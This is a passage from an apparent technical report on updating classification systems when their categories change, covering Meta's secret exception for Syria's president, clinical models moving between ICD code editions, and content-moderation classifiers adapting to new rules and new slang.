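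Much of this disagreement depends on whether civilians used posts like these to protect themselves. The video received almost 5,000 views in 15 minutes, but that does not prove that anyone fled or took shelter because of it. The Board recommended that Meta study a sample of removed posts from several conflicts. Meta replied in *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) that it would consult experts but did not expect to carry out formal research.

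The appeal succeeded about ten months after the removals, too late for the posts to help anyone follow the offensive. Appeals can correct a record and improve a rule, but in a fast-moving conflict they are too slow to restore information while it is still useful. Meta could have granted a newsworthiness exception at the time, but only its content policy team can do so. The team granted only 32 worldwide in the year to June 2024, and none in the months before Assad fell.

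### Meta's unpublished exception

On 25 February 2025 Meta told its reviewers to allow official communications from al-Sharaa in his role as president, such as speeches, press releases and interviews. Reviewers still had to remove content supporting HTS. On 20 May Meta extended the exception to other posts about him, including favourable ones. It had no similar guidance for any other member of the transitional government, so users could not necessarily share a statement by a minister who had belonged to HTS.

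The exception made enforcement fit events better, but the public learned of it only when the Board announced its cases. The Board faulted Meta for this under the human rights principle of legality, which requires that people be able to find out what a rule forbids and adjust their behaviour, and that those who enforce it not have unlimited discretion. A secret permission fails the first requirement much as a secret ban does. A Syrian journalist who knew only the published policy would have had good reason not to quote the president, even after reviewers had been told to leave such posts up.

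Secrecy also causes practical problems. Users can't cite an exception in an appeal if they don't know about it, and outsiders can't check whether reviewers apply it evenly or whether it has expired. The company can even lose track of the exception. Robertson's *Facebook accidentally lost a piece of its moderation policy for three years* describes how this happened to an earlier exception, which let users discuss the prison conditions of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan. If that exception had been public, someone would probably have noticed sooner that Facebook had stopped applying it.

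Meta says in *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* that it keeps its list secret to reduce security and legal risks and to stop dangerous groups from evading enforcement. The evasion argument is weak here, since it is hard to see how a terrorist group would benefit from knowing that users may quote Syria's president. Legal risk is a more plausible concern, because the US still listed al-Sharaa when Meta made the exception. But the same risk would have been a reason not to make the exception at all.

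The Board also found that reviewers had a longer list of permitted topics than the public did. The published policy names news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, while the internal guidance lists twelve categories, including elections, ceasefires, disaster relief and satire.

### Whether HTS is still on Meta's list

Meta does not appear to have announced a decision on HTS, and outsiders can't tell whether the group is still on the list because the list is secret. But Meta's published conditions limit when it could have removed the group. According to Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update*, since January 2024 a group can leave the list only if the US does not designate it as an FTO, an SDGT or a drug kingpin. The group must also have given up violence and hate, and must not be a symbol of them or a means of inciting others.

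The US revocation of July 2025 did not meet the first condition. Reuters' *US revokes foreign terrorist designation for Syria’s HTS* (2025) concerns only the FTO designation, and HTS remained an SDGT until 24 August 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026). Meta was still evaluating whether HTS qualified for removal when the Board published its decision in October 2025, but HTS could not yet have qualified under Meta's conditions.

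The remaining designation had little practical effect by then. Al-Monitor's *US lifts Syria's terror designation after 47 years* (2026) explains that US waivers and licences already permitted dealings with the Syrian government. But Meta's condition depends on the formal designation, regardless of such waivers. A rule that copies another body's list can therefore preserve a restriction that the body has largely stopped applying.

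Since August 2026 the decision has been Meta's alone. HTS no longer exists as an organisation, but people who want to incite violence could still use its name and flag as symbols, so the last condition leaves room for judgement. Alkhalouf (2026), in *Syrie : des discussions avec Meta pour relancer les services commerciaux*, reports for the Syrian state news agency that in October 2026 Syria's communications minister and Meta's regional director discussed restoring commercial services.

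### Three arrangements compared

The official owner of an ontology can keep sole power to correct it, the operator can add its own temporary exceptions, or a learned component can propose changes for a person to approve.

| Arrangement | Delay | Typical errors | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner changes an entry | Months or years | Every user applies the same outdated entry | Clear, if the owner publishes decisions and hears appeals |
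| The operator adds a recorded temporary exception | Days or weeks | The exception is too broad, too narrow or outlives its purpose | Clear only if the operator names a responsible person and publishes the exception |
| A model proposes changes and a person approves them | Possibly hours, plus the time for review | Approvers accept bad proposals, and the model misses some changes | Falls on the approver, who may not have the time or evidence to decide well |

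In the HTS case, Meta made its exception 27 days after al-Sharaa took office, whereas the UN took 394 days to remove the group and the US took 572. The comparison is a little unfair to the governments, which had a harder decision. Meta only had to decide whether people could quote a president, while the governments had to decide whether to lift sanctions such as asset freezes on a group whose members had tortured and killed civilians.

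For a sanctions list, leaving changes to the owner is usually worth the delay. If each bank could make its own exceptions, a sanctioned person would only need to find the most lenient bank. The owner can make exceptions itself, as the US did for Syria. In 2025, the Treasury published General License 25, which authorised transactions that HTS's role in the government might otherwise have made illegal. Any bank could rely on the licence and show it to an auditor.

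Even a published exception has to be withdrawn properly when it is no longer needed. The Treasury revoked the licence on the day HTS left the US list, because nobody needed it any more. Baker McKenzie advised companies that had relied on it to update their internal authorisations and screening records. On the day of the delisting, the Treasury also designated two former HTS affiliates again, on separate grounds. A bank that deleted every entry linked to HTS after the delisting would have unblocked two people who were still under sanctions.

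Temporary exceptions by the operator make more sense where it owns the rule and delay itself causes harm, as on a social media platform. The operator should record what the exception covers, why it exists, who approved it, when it started and when it is due for review. Meta's guidance had a defined scope and a time limit, but the company didn't publish it. An operator can also reduce the penalty without changing the category. The Board suggested that during a conflict Meta could suspend strikes, its penalty points against accounts, for users whose intent is unclear when they share a listed group's statements. It wanted Meta to announce any such measure. In December 2025 Meta said it was assessing whether this was feasible.

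A learned component could detect some changes before any official does. By February 2025, a model monitoring news and posts could have flagged that people were calling a man on the list president. The flag would be a reason to review his entry, but it couldn't settle whether he should stay on the list. The model might also recommend removing a group because its supporters had falsely posted thousands of times that it had disbanded, so the approver needs evidence from outside the platform.

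The quality of the review matters as much as that of the model. Suppose ten of a platform's 1,000 entries need a change, and a model proposes 60 changes, nine of them correct. If the reviewer accepts those nine and rejects 95 per cent of the other 51, two or three wrong changes get through. If a hurried reviewer rejects only 80 per cent, about ten get through, which is more than the number of correct changes. The same problem will arise whenever most proposals are wrong and the reviewer has little time. The platform should therefore plant bad proposals and measure how often reviewers reject them.

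The arrangements can also work together. A model could propose a change, a person at the platform could grant a published 60-day exception, and the owner of the list could decide whether to change the entry. For medical codes, a model could find a cluster of unexplained cases, a hospital could label them locally, and the national committee could decide whether to add a new code. If the operator's classifier learned from earlier decisions, it may also need retraining.

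### Responsibility for a known mismatch

An operator that knows about a mismatch but can't correct it must still decide how to use the system in the meantime. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) examines how Australian law might treat harm from faulty clinical software. Its invented case has the same fault as the carvedilol alert, which did not recognise carvedilol as a beta-blocker. In it, a doctor follows the alert and prescribes a second beta-blocker, and the patient dies of an overdose.

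Prictor expects a court would probably find that the doctor breached the duty of care, because the software is meant only to support a decision. A negligence claim against the software developer would be harder, since the patient's family would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty. The doctor, who has the least control over the drug classes, may therefore carry most of the legal risk. Prictor argues that developers should let users see where the software's content comes from and how current it is. The analysis does not cover the hospital's own liability.

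A court judging negligence would consider how likely the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Both count more heavily against an operator once someone has reported the fault, because the risk is then known and warning users is easy. Starling took almost two years to act on its regulator's warning, although the fault was in its own software and the bank could have corrected it at any time.

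When a faulty clinical alert can't be fixed immediately, leaving it on can be safer than switching it off. The amiodarone alert still worked for patients with the old code, so removing it would have ended their reminders. The hospital could have kept it running, warned doctors that it missed newer patients, and searched the records for those patients by the new code until somebody corrected the rule.

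## Moving a clinical model to a new version of medical codes

When a country replaces its medical codes, hospitals have to use the new ones from a fixed date, whether or not their models are ready. The change affects models that take codes as input, such as those that predict a patient's risk of death, and models that suggest codes for a doctor's notes. The United States switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015.

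### The change from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM

The number of diagnosis codes grew almost fivefold, from 14,567 in ICD-9-CM in 2015 to 71,486 in ICD-10-CM in 2017, according to Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*. ICD-9-CM codes had three to five characters, mostly digits, while ICD-10-CM codes have three to seven and mix letters with digits, which leaves room for details such as the side of the body. Niyirora (2021) reports in *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* that the number of hospital procedure codes grew even more, from about 4,000 to 72,000.

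Many of the changes combined, dropped or added distinctions rather than simply splitting a code. Under ICD-9-CM, coders could record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, while ICD-10-CM has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar. The new edition also dropped the distinction between codes for before, during and after delivery, and added codes for the week of pregnancy. A patient's list of codes could therefore look quite different after the switch even if nothing about the patient had changed.

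To help with the switch, the US government published two files called General Equivalence Mappings. The forward file lists candidate ICD-10-CM codes for each ICD-9-CM code, and the backward file does the reverse. Each entry has a five-digit flag. The first digit is 0 for an exact match and 1 for an approximate one. If the third digit is 1, the code translates into a combination of codes, and the last two digits show which candidates belong together.

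At least three-quarters of the old diagnosis codes had only one candidate in the forward file, but Niyirora's figures imply that one code had more than 500. Even a single candidate isn't necessarily equivalent to the old code. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) cites a finding that 24.3 per cent of ICD-9-CM codes have an exact match in ICD-10-CM, while Ellis and colleagues cite 5 per cent for one-to-one mappings. The figures come from different earlier studies, which probably defined a match differently.

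Mapping a record back to the old edition and then forward again can change its code, because the two files are not exact inverses. For example, if the backward file maps both A and B to the old code X, and the forward file maps X to A, a record coded B comes out as A.

### Jumps in diagnostic categories

Insurers and researchers usually group codes into broader categories, which should make a change of edition less visible. Ellis and colleagues tested this on insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, with data on more than 18 million privately insured people under 65 in every month. For each category, they fitted a model of the form

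rate = a + b·t + c·after + d·(t × after) + month effects

where t is time and "after" is 1 from October 2015 and 0 before. The term with c captures a sudden jump and the term with d a change in trend. The researchers called a change large if it was at least 20 per cent of the rate in September 2015.

| Grouping system | Categories | Large sudden jump | Large total change by December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
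| WHO chapters | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| HHS-HCC, used to share money among health plans | 127 | 20 (16%) | 30 (24%) |
| AHRQ-CCS, used for research and quality measurement | 282 | 46 (16%) | 61 (22%) |

The population's age and sex hardly changed in October 2015, and 99.8 per cent of that month's diagnoses already used the new codes. The largest changes are also unlikely to come from fitting straight lines to curved trends, though this can create false jumps. Recorded heart attacks rose by 132 per cent in the HHS-HCC system but showed no meaningful change in AHRQ-CCS, because HHS-HCC began to include one common type of heart attack in the category in 2015, while AHRQ-CCS had always included it.

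Patients also appear to have moved between diabetes categories. The rate of diabetes with chronic complications rose by about 25 per 10,000 people (92 per cent, from 27.5), while the rate of diabetes without complications fell by about 22 per 10,000 (19 per cent, from 116.8).

Doctors and coders rarely used many of the more specific codes in 2015 and 2016, and began to use them regularly only in 2017. A model trained on data from the first months after a switch therefore learns coding habits that are still changing.

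### Errors from mapping a split code back

Suppose 1,000 patients have code X in the old edition, and 10 per cent of them die. The new edition splits X into A, with 800 patients and 5 per cent mortality, and B, with 200 patients and 30 per cent mortality. A hospital maps both new codes back to X so that it can keep using its old model. If the model has no other information about these patients, it predicts a 10 per cent risk of death for all of them.

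| New code | Patients | Actual deaths | Predicted deaths | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The total is right because the two errors cancel out. If the hospital gives extra monitoring to anyone with a risk above 15 per cent, no patient with B qualifies, although patients with B account for 60 of the 100 deaths. The total also becomes wrong when the mix of patients changes. With 500 patients in each group, the model would still predict 100 deaths, but 175 patients would die.

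The loss also makes the model worse at ranking patients by risk. A common measure of this is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among these 1,000 patients, the model with X has an AUC of 0.5, while a model that could tell A from B would reach 0.72.

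Mapping the old records to the new codes does not recover the distinction between A and B. If the hospital assigns all of them to A, a new model learns a risk of 10 per cent for A and gets no examples of B. If it splits them at random between A and B in the ratio 80 to 20, the model learns a risk of 10 per cent for both. Only other information, such as test results or the original notes, can show which old patients belonged in B.

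### Sepsis models before and after the switch

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, is an early demonstration of the effect on models. The researchers wanted to know how the performance of commercial models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would change over time. They had no access to the models of Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, or Dascena, a maker of prediction software, so they built their own from the companies' published feature lists. The results therefore don't measure how the commercial products performed.

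Dascena's list was age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature. Epic's had more than 40 features, including laboratory results, medication and diagnoses of chronic illness. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 in the MIMIC-IV database, then tested both models on later patients without retraining. The table shows the AUC for the first and last periods.

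| Features | Model | 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dascena | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| Dascena | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.640 |
| Epic | Neural network | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Epic | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Epic without diagnosis codes | Neural network | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Epic without diagnosis codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.633 |

With the Epic features, the neural network ended up little better than chance. Its training data contained only ICD-9 diagnosis codes, so it could not use the ICD-10 codes of later patients. Removing the diagnosis codes and retraining the network raised its AUC in the last period by 0.146. The logistic regression declined about as much without the codes as with them, so something else must have caused most of its decline. Yang and colleagues also found that the hospital had changed the timing of samples for infection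 tests, which affected the recorded time of sepsis onset.

Removing the codes can lower a model's performance. On randomly mixed years, the logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.724 to 0.669 without them, while the neural network's barely changed, from 0.787 to 0.783. The researchers concluded that the codes hadn't improved overall performance in the first place, which holds for the neural network but not for the logistic regression.

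### Grouping and reweighting old records

Grouping can work very well when only the identifiers change. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied a Boston hospital that replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008. The change, which was unrelated to ICD, gave every measurement a new identifier. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. Models that used the 181 raw items lost accuracy abruptly, even though the researchers retrained them every year on all earlier data. The AUC of a random forest that predicted death fell by up to 0.29.

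The researchers then had experts sort the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, such as heart rate and blood glucose, and convert them to common units. With these groups, the largest fall shrank to 0.06. An automatic grouping based on the items' descriptions helped some models but failed with the random forest. The manual groups were specific to this database, so another hospital would have to define its own.

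Diagnosis codes are harder to group because their meanings change along with their identifiers. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) predicted heart failure and stroke in patients with coronary artery disease. They mapped all ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 with the official files and kept only the first three characters. A model trained on patients up to 2013 still got worse rapidly between October and December 2015. Fernández-Narro and colleagues grouped the codes in MIMIC-IV into chapters and also found that the data from 2015 onwards differed from earlier data.

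To reduce the effect, Lee, Yin and Zhang gave each old patient a weight. If code k appears nᵢₖ times in the records of patient i, who has weight wᵢ, the weighted share of that code is

dₖ = Σᵢ wᵢnᵢₖ / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢnᵢⱼ

where j runs over all codes. The method chooses weights that bring these shares close to those in the first three months of new data. It also does the same for a neural network's summary of each patient's history. All six prediction models improved, but not by much. In one typical case, accuracy in predicting heart failure a year ahead rose from 53.1 to 53.4 per cent, in a test where guessing would give 50.

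The old records themselves were more valuable. A model trained only on the three months of new data predicted heart failure a year ahead with an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.66 when the researchers added more than three years of reweighted old data. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of having far more patients. Weights also can't undo a split. In the invented example, they could make code X more or less common but couldn't show which patients with that code had B.

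### Training on both editions

Liu and Nguyen tried a different way to use old records, for models that suggest codes from a patient's notes. Such models usually have a fixed set of outputs, one for each code in the training data. Liu and Nguyen's model instead uses separate components to read the notes and each code's official description, then estimates how well the two match. Since every code in both editions has a description, the same model can learn from records coded in either.

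The researchers combined two sets of ICD-9 records with one set of ICD-10 records, all from the same Boston hospital. Of the 26,000 ICD-10 codes in the data, about 18,000 appeared fewer than ten times. Adding the ICD-9 records raised the F1 score on these rare codes from 8.4 to 10.7 per cent, a relative gain of 27 per cent, but the model still got most of them wrong.

On the 8,000 more frequent codes, the score for all predictions pooled rose from 57.5 to 58.0, and the score that weights every code equally rose from 27.9 to 29.9. An established model trained on ICD-10 alone scored 58.5 and 21.1 on the same measures. The established model is thus slightly better on the codes that make up most of a coder's work but much worse on the rest. One shared model also replaced three separate ones and had less than a tenth of their combined parameters.

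Liu and Nguyen suggest that the model benefits from clinical meaning that the two editions share, since most codes have no exact match in the other edition. But the ICD-9 records also gave the model many more notes to learn from. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to add the same number of ICD-10 records instead. Both editions also existed when training began, so the experiment did not test whether the model can use a code from a later update after reading only its description.

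### Six ways to move a model

| Choice | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Map old records forward | Old records can train a model that uses the new codes | The mapping can't add detail that the old codes lack |
| Map new records back | The existing model keeps running | New distinctions disappear, and errors can cancel out in the total |
| Group codes | Changes to single codes matter less | Groups can still jump, as the heart attack category did |
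| Drop codes | The model no longer depends on the edition | Information about chronic illness may be lost |
| Retrain on new records only | The model learns the codes as coders now use them | Records are scarce at first, and coding habits are still changing |
| Train on both editions | The model can use all records | The gains come from one hospital and from models that suggest codes |

For a risk model already in use, mapping back is reasonable as a temporary measure if the hospital checks the codes that have split. Dropping the codes is better if a model without them performs about as well, as Yang and colleagues' neural network did. Eventually, the hospital will usually need to retrain the model, and can then group codes with stable meanings and keep important new distinctions, such as the one between A and B, as separate inputs.

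### Language models and yearly updates

The US codes have kept changing every year since 2015. A language model isn't limited to a fixed set of outputs, so it can use a new code without retraining if somebody supplies it. Otherwise it relies on the editions in its training data. For a patient with a BMI of 18.0 in December 2026, it might suggest the old code Z68.1, which a check against the current list would reject. For plantar fasciitis it might suggest M72.2, which the check would accept because the code still exists, though with a narrower meaning.

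Asking the model how recent its knowledge is doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated when various models' training data ended and compared the estimates with the dates the models gave. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 gave October 2023, but the estimate was July 2024. Amazon's Nova Lite gave October 2021, but the estimate was February 2023.

When Born and colleagues asked language models for SNOMED CT codes without a search tool, between 19 and 54 per cent of the distinct codes broke the vocabulary's formatting rules. Most of these had a wrong check digit, a final digit that software can calculate from the others. The retired codes had correct check digits because they were once valid, so software has to look up each code's status in the current release to catch them. A few retired codes remained when the models chose from search results, and these may have come from inactive entries in the search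 index.

A system that looks up codes in the official files depends much less on training data. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, built a system that follows the procedure of human coders. It picks out passages in the notes that may justify a code, searches the alphabetical index for matching terms, checks the candidates against the code hierarchy and guidelines, and resolves conflicts between codes. An operator could update it by replacing the index, hierarchy and guidelines, without retraining the language model. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes a simpler system that reads its 74,719 codes from a text file, which users can replace with a newer one.

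Choosing from the full list of codes is harder, though. A mid-sized version of Motzfeldt and colleagues' system had an F1 score of 0.38 with about 1,000 candidate codes and 0.32 with all 70,000. A conventional classifier reached 0.48 on the short list, helped by training data from the same hospital's intensive-care units. The researchers concluded that no existing system was ready to replace human coders.

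In a more recent and stricter test, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026, *Tasks over Application Manuals*) gave GPT-5 discharge summaries from 1,000 real cases, together with the 2019 coding guidelines, a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes. None of the four methods they tried got the exact set of codes right in more than 1 per cent of cases. One missing or extra code made the whole case wrong, so a method could get most of a case's codes right and still fail it. The conventional classifier in Motzfeldt and colleagues' study, which used a different set of records, got only 2 per cent of cases completely right. GPT-5's successors may do better.

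Further training can improve a language model's coding. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding (2026)* reports a substantial gain for an openly available model after training on artificial clinical notes. But such training also teaches the model a particular edition of the codes, so the operator has to repeat some of the work after an update. Training can also make errors harder to notice by replacing invalid codes with valid but wrong ones. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), a German study of tumour records, invalid location codes for tumours of the blood and bone marrow fell from 11 to 2 per cent after training, but accuracy also fell, from 2 per cent to zero. For skin tumours, accuracy rose from 3 to 32 per cent and invalid codes almost disappeared.

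### The move to ICD-11

The next major change for US hospitals will be the move from ICD-10-CM to ICD-11, which Liu and Nguyen described in May 2026 only as anticipated.

ICD-11 has a different code structure from ICD-10, and some ICD-10 codes have no equivalent in it. Coders can also join several ICD-11 codes to describe one condition. A model that treats each code as a separate input would lose the information about which codes belong together, even if every code had a good mapping.

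Earlier switches in other countries suggest that the first records after a change of codes need extra care. Niyirora cites a Swiss study in which coding errors for patients' additional illnesses rose after the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, then fell as coders gained experience. A Canadian study found little overall difference in validity between the two editions but clear discrepancies for some conditions, including dementia and HIV.

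### An order of work for a migration

1. List every code that the model, its training labels and its output rules use, along with the edition. Names aren't enough. John, Kors and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data*, describe a model with two inputs that were both called "Diabetes Mellitus". Only the codes, 250.00 and 250.02, showed that one meant uncontrolled diabetes. Of the 59 dementia models they reviewed, just nine came with a full specification.
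2. Keep the original code and its edition in every record, and store any mapped code in a separate field. If the mapping later turns out to be wrong, the hospital can then redo it.
3. Decide which mappings need a clinician's attention. Niyirora proposes ranking codes by the uncertainty of their translation and by how often the hospital uses them. In the simplest version, a code with m candidates has an uncertainty of log₂ m, so eight candidates give 3 bits and a single candidate gives none. For a model, it also makes sense to consider how strongly each code affects the prediction.
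4. Have coders assign codes from both editions to the same sample of records. The sample must be large enough for the rarer new codes. In the invented example, 200 old records of X would contain about 40 patients with B, and the estimate of their mortality would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.
5. Choose one of the six approaches for each group of codes, then run the old and new versions of the model side by side without showing the new predictions to doctors.
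6. Switch according to the date that determines the valid edition, such as the discharge date, rather than the date on which the software processes the record. Keep the old version available for late records and in case the new one fails.
7. Repeat the tests after several months, when coders have settled into the new edition, and retrain if necessary.

### Tests for a completed migration

The hospital should set the limits for each test before it sees the results.

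| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Look up every code in new records, in the mapping and in the model's vocabulary | Each code is valid on the record's date and reaches the model |
| Run the model on the sample with codes from both editions | Few patients cross a treatment threshold merely because the edition changed |
| Chart the monthly rate of each category across the switch | Every large jump has a known cause |
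| Compare predicted and actual outcomes for each important new code | The predictions are right for A and B separately, not just for their total |
| Give a language model cases that involve retired, new and redefined codes, with dates before and after the update | It uses the edition valid on each date |
| Repeat the accuracy test on patients selected by laboratory results | Performance is about the same before and after the switch |

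The laboratory test is useful because the other tests partly rely on the codes. Whitlock, Leroy and colleagues (2024), in *ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning*, selected patients from a large US research database separately by diagnosis code and by blood test. For Valley fever, a fungal infection, they found 811 patients by code and 619 by blood test, but only 24 by both. For heart attacks, the figures were 14,875 by code, 23,598 by blood test and 6,531 by both.

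Neither method exactly identifies the patients who had the disease. Doctors sometimes enter a code for a suspected illness and leave it in place after a negative test, and troponin can be high for reasons other than a heart attack. But a new code set doesn't change what a blood test with a fixed threshold measures. If a model's accuracy falls for patients chosen by code but stays the same for those chosen by blood test, the likely cause is a change in who receives the code. If it falls in both groups, the hospital should first check whether the new codes are reaching the model correctly.

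## Updating a content moderation system when its categories change

A social media platform can change its own rules overnight, and its users can invent a new insult at any time, whereas a hospital learns about new diagnosis codes months before they take effect. Platforms use models called classifiers to label each post as allowed or forbidden, and engineers usually train them on posts that moderators have already judged. New rules and new insults both leave a classifier out of date, but they need different repairs.

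### New rules and new words

When the platform rewrites a rule, the correct labels for some existing posts change. This is concept shift, as in the revision of a code set. Training on more of the old labels for those posts would only reinforce the old rule. When users change their language, the old labels are still correct, but none of the labeled posts contain the new words. The platform can keep the old examples but needs to add new ones.

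Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 posts correctly, and a new policy reverses the correct label of 200 posts. If errors are as common among these 200 as elsewhere, 190 of them had the right label and now have the wrong one, while the other ten are now right by accident. The classifier is correct on 950 − 190 + 10 = 770 posts, so its accuracy falls from 95 to 77 per cent with no change in the content. For an old accuracy a and a reversed share r,

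new accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

Policies often change for borderline posts, where classifiers make most of their mistakes. For example, a classifier might label 950 of 1,000 posts correctly before a policy change reverses the correct label for 200 of the 1,000. If all 50 errors were among the reversed posts, those 50 labels would become correct and the other 150 would become wrong, so accuracy would fall from 95 to 85 per cent. If none of the errors were among them, it would fall to 75 per cent.

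Now suppose the rule stays the same. Of the 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. Users then replace a familiar slur with a new word in 40 of the hateful posts, and the classifier catches only four of those. It now catches 61 of the 100 hateful posts, but its overall accuracy falls only from 95 to about 92 per cent. A platform that tracks only accuracy could easily miss how many more hateful posts are getting through.

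A platform knows when its rules change because it writes them. New language spreads gradually, but incoming posts contain evidence of it, such as a word that was rare a month ago and is now common. A new meaning for a familiar word is harder to spot because the spelling stays the same. In Britain, for example, "gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult.

### Measuring the effect of language change

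In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on labelled Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 posts to 0.60 for 2022 posts. Most of the other models also did worse on newer hateful posts, but better on newer harmless ones. The researchers argue that the models rely too much on older associations between words and hate.

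Much of the fall probably came from hateful posts becoming rarer in the test data, since F1 depends on how common they are. One small model in the test scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled every post harmless. If a share h of the posts is harmless, such a model has an F1 of 2h/(1 + h) on harmless posts. Its scores of 0.67 for 2017 and 0.83 for 2022 imply that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 but only about 30 per cent in 2022. Given those proportions, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81 per cent of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31 to 36 per cent. GPT-4o did get somewhat worse, but much less than its F1 scores suggest.

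In a second experiment, which gives cleaner evidence, the researchers replaced one word in each of 341 Reddit sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, so their labels should not have changed. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10 per cent of the sentences, and GPT-4o did so for 9 per cent. The coinages were general words, such as "doomscrolling", so the experiment doesn't measure how well models handle new slurs.

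Platforms can look for new terms in user reports and successful appeals, then have moderators label recent posts that contain them. *HALTT* (2026) describes a way to build a lexicon that records how the senses of hateful terms have changed over more than a century. A platform could use the dates of these senses to find old posts in which a word such as "gammon" still had its harmless meaning.

### Relabelling and retraining

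After a rule change, the most direct repair is to find the stored posts that the new rule affects, have moderators relabel them, and retrain the classifier. The search has to find most of these posts, because when similar posts have conflicting labels, the retrained model learns the majority label. If 20,000 similar posts need the opposite label and the search finds only 8,000, the other 12,000 keep their old label and the model continues to apply the old rule.

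Moderators' past decisions may not have followed the old rule. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) examined more than 193,000 model decisions on posts from Reddit communities and found that most of the model's apparent misses, as measured against moderators' past labels, were defensible under the written rules. A platform that relabels only the posts its new rule affects would keep such inconsistencies in the rest of its data.

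Labels from another platform need the same care. For its image classifier *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google relabelled part of a public test set under its own policies. So few images still counted as dangerous or violent that Google stopped reporting F1 for those two categories. Google also used a larger model, Gemini 2 Flash, to label the training data from the policy text and a few examples. This makes relabelling much faster, but if the larger model misapplies a rule, the classifier learns the same error.

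### Classifiers that read the policy

A policy-conditioned classifier computes f(x, P), where x is a post and P is the text of the current policy, whereas an ordinary classifier computes f(x) from the post alone. In principle, the platform can change decisions by editing P, without retraining the model. But the model's decisions can depend very little on P, for example if it blocks every picture of a weapon regardless of the policy on weapons.

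Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained a model to avoid this. They showed it the same image under a policy P₁ that forbids it and a policy P₂ that allows it. Part of the training penalty was

L = max(0, m − [s(x, P₁) − s(x, P₂)])

where s is the model's score for blocking the image and m is a required margin. A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same score and incurs the full penalty m. The penalty disappears only when the score under P₁ is higher by at least m. Without this term, the average F1 of the larger of their two models fell from 76.9 to 59.2 per cent.

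The test has 2,000 items, made from 265 images and 28 policies, 12 of which did not appear in training. One policy might allow nudity in medical images while another forbids all nudity. A paired score counts a pair of opposite cases as correct only if the model gets both right. If half of the items should be blocked, a model that blocks everything has an F1 of 67 per cent but a paired score of zero. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

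| Model | F1, familiar policies | Paired score, familiar policies | F1, new policies | Paired score, new policies | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 0.16 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 | 6.0 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 1.0 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6 | 4.2 | 54.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 s |

GuardReasoner, a specialised safety model, has a respectable F1 but almost never changes its decision correctly when the policy changes. PolicyShiftGuard changes its decision correctly much more often, even under new policies, but its F1 drops by 20 points under those policies. Its accuracy under new policies is 70 per cent, against 78 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task. The tested policies are short, structured and mostly in English, so the results may not apply to a long legal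 document.

A rule change can add a ban or lift one, and a model may handle one better than the other. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *SingGuard*. They compared their model, which can check a post against the rules one by one before it answers, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. They tested four situations, with 500 examples each.

| Situation | Qwen3-VL-8B, correct | SingGuard, correct |
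|---|---|---|
| Forbidden before and after | 52% | 76% |
| Allowed before and after | 94% | 92% |
| Newly allowed | 74% | 72% |
| Newly forbidden | 38% | 57% |

The average rose from 65 to 74 per cent, but SingGuard still missed 43 per cent of newly forbidden content and was slightly worse than the general model on newly allowed content. Other models wrote and checked the added rules, and these rules may be clearer than those a platform would write under pressure.

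### Rules that did not appear in training

Good results on an unfamiliar set of categories don't necessarily mean that a model can follow a changed rule. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn each rule into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The model's score is

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

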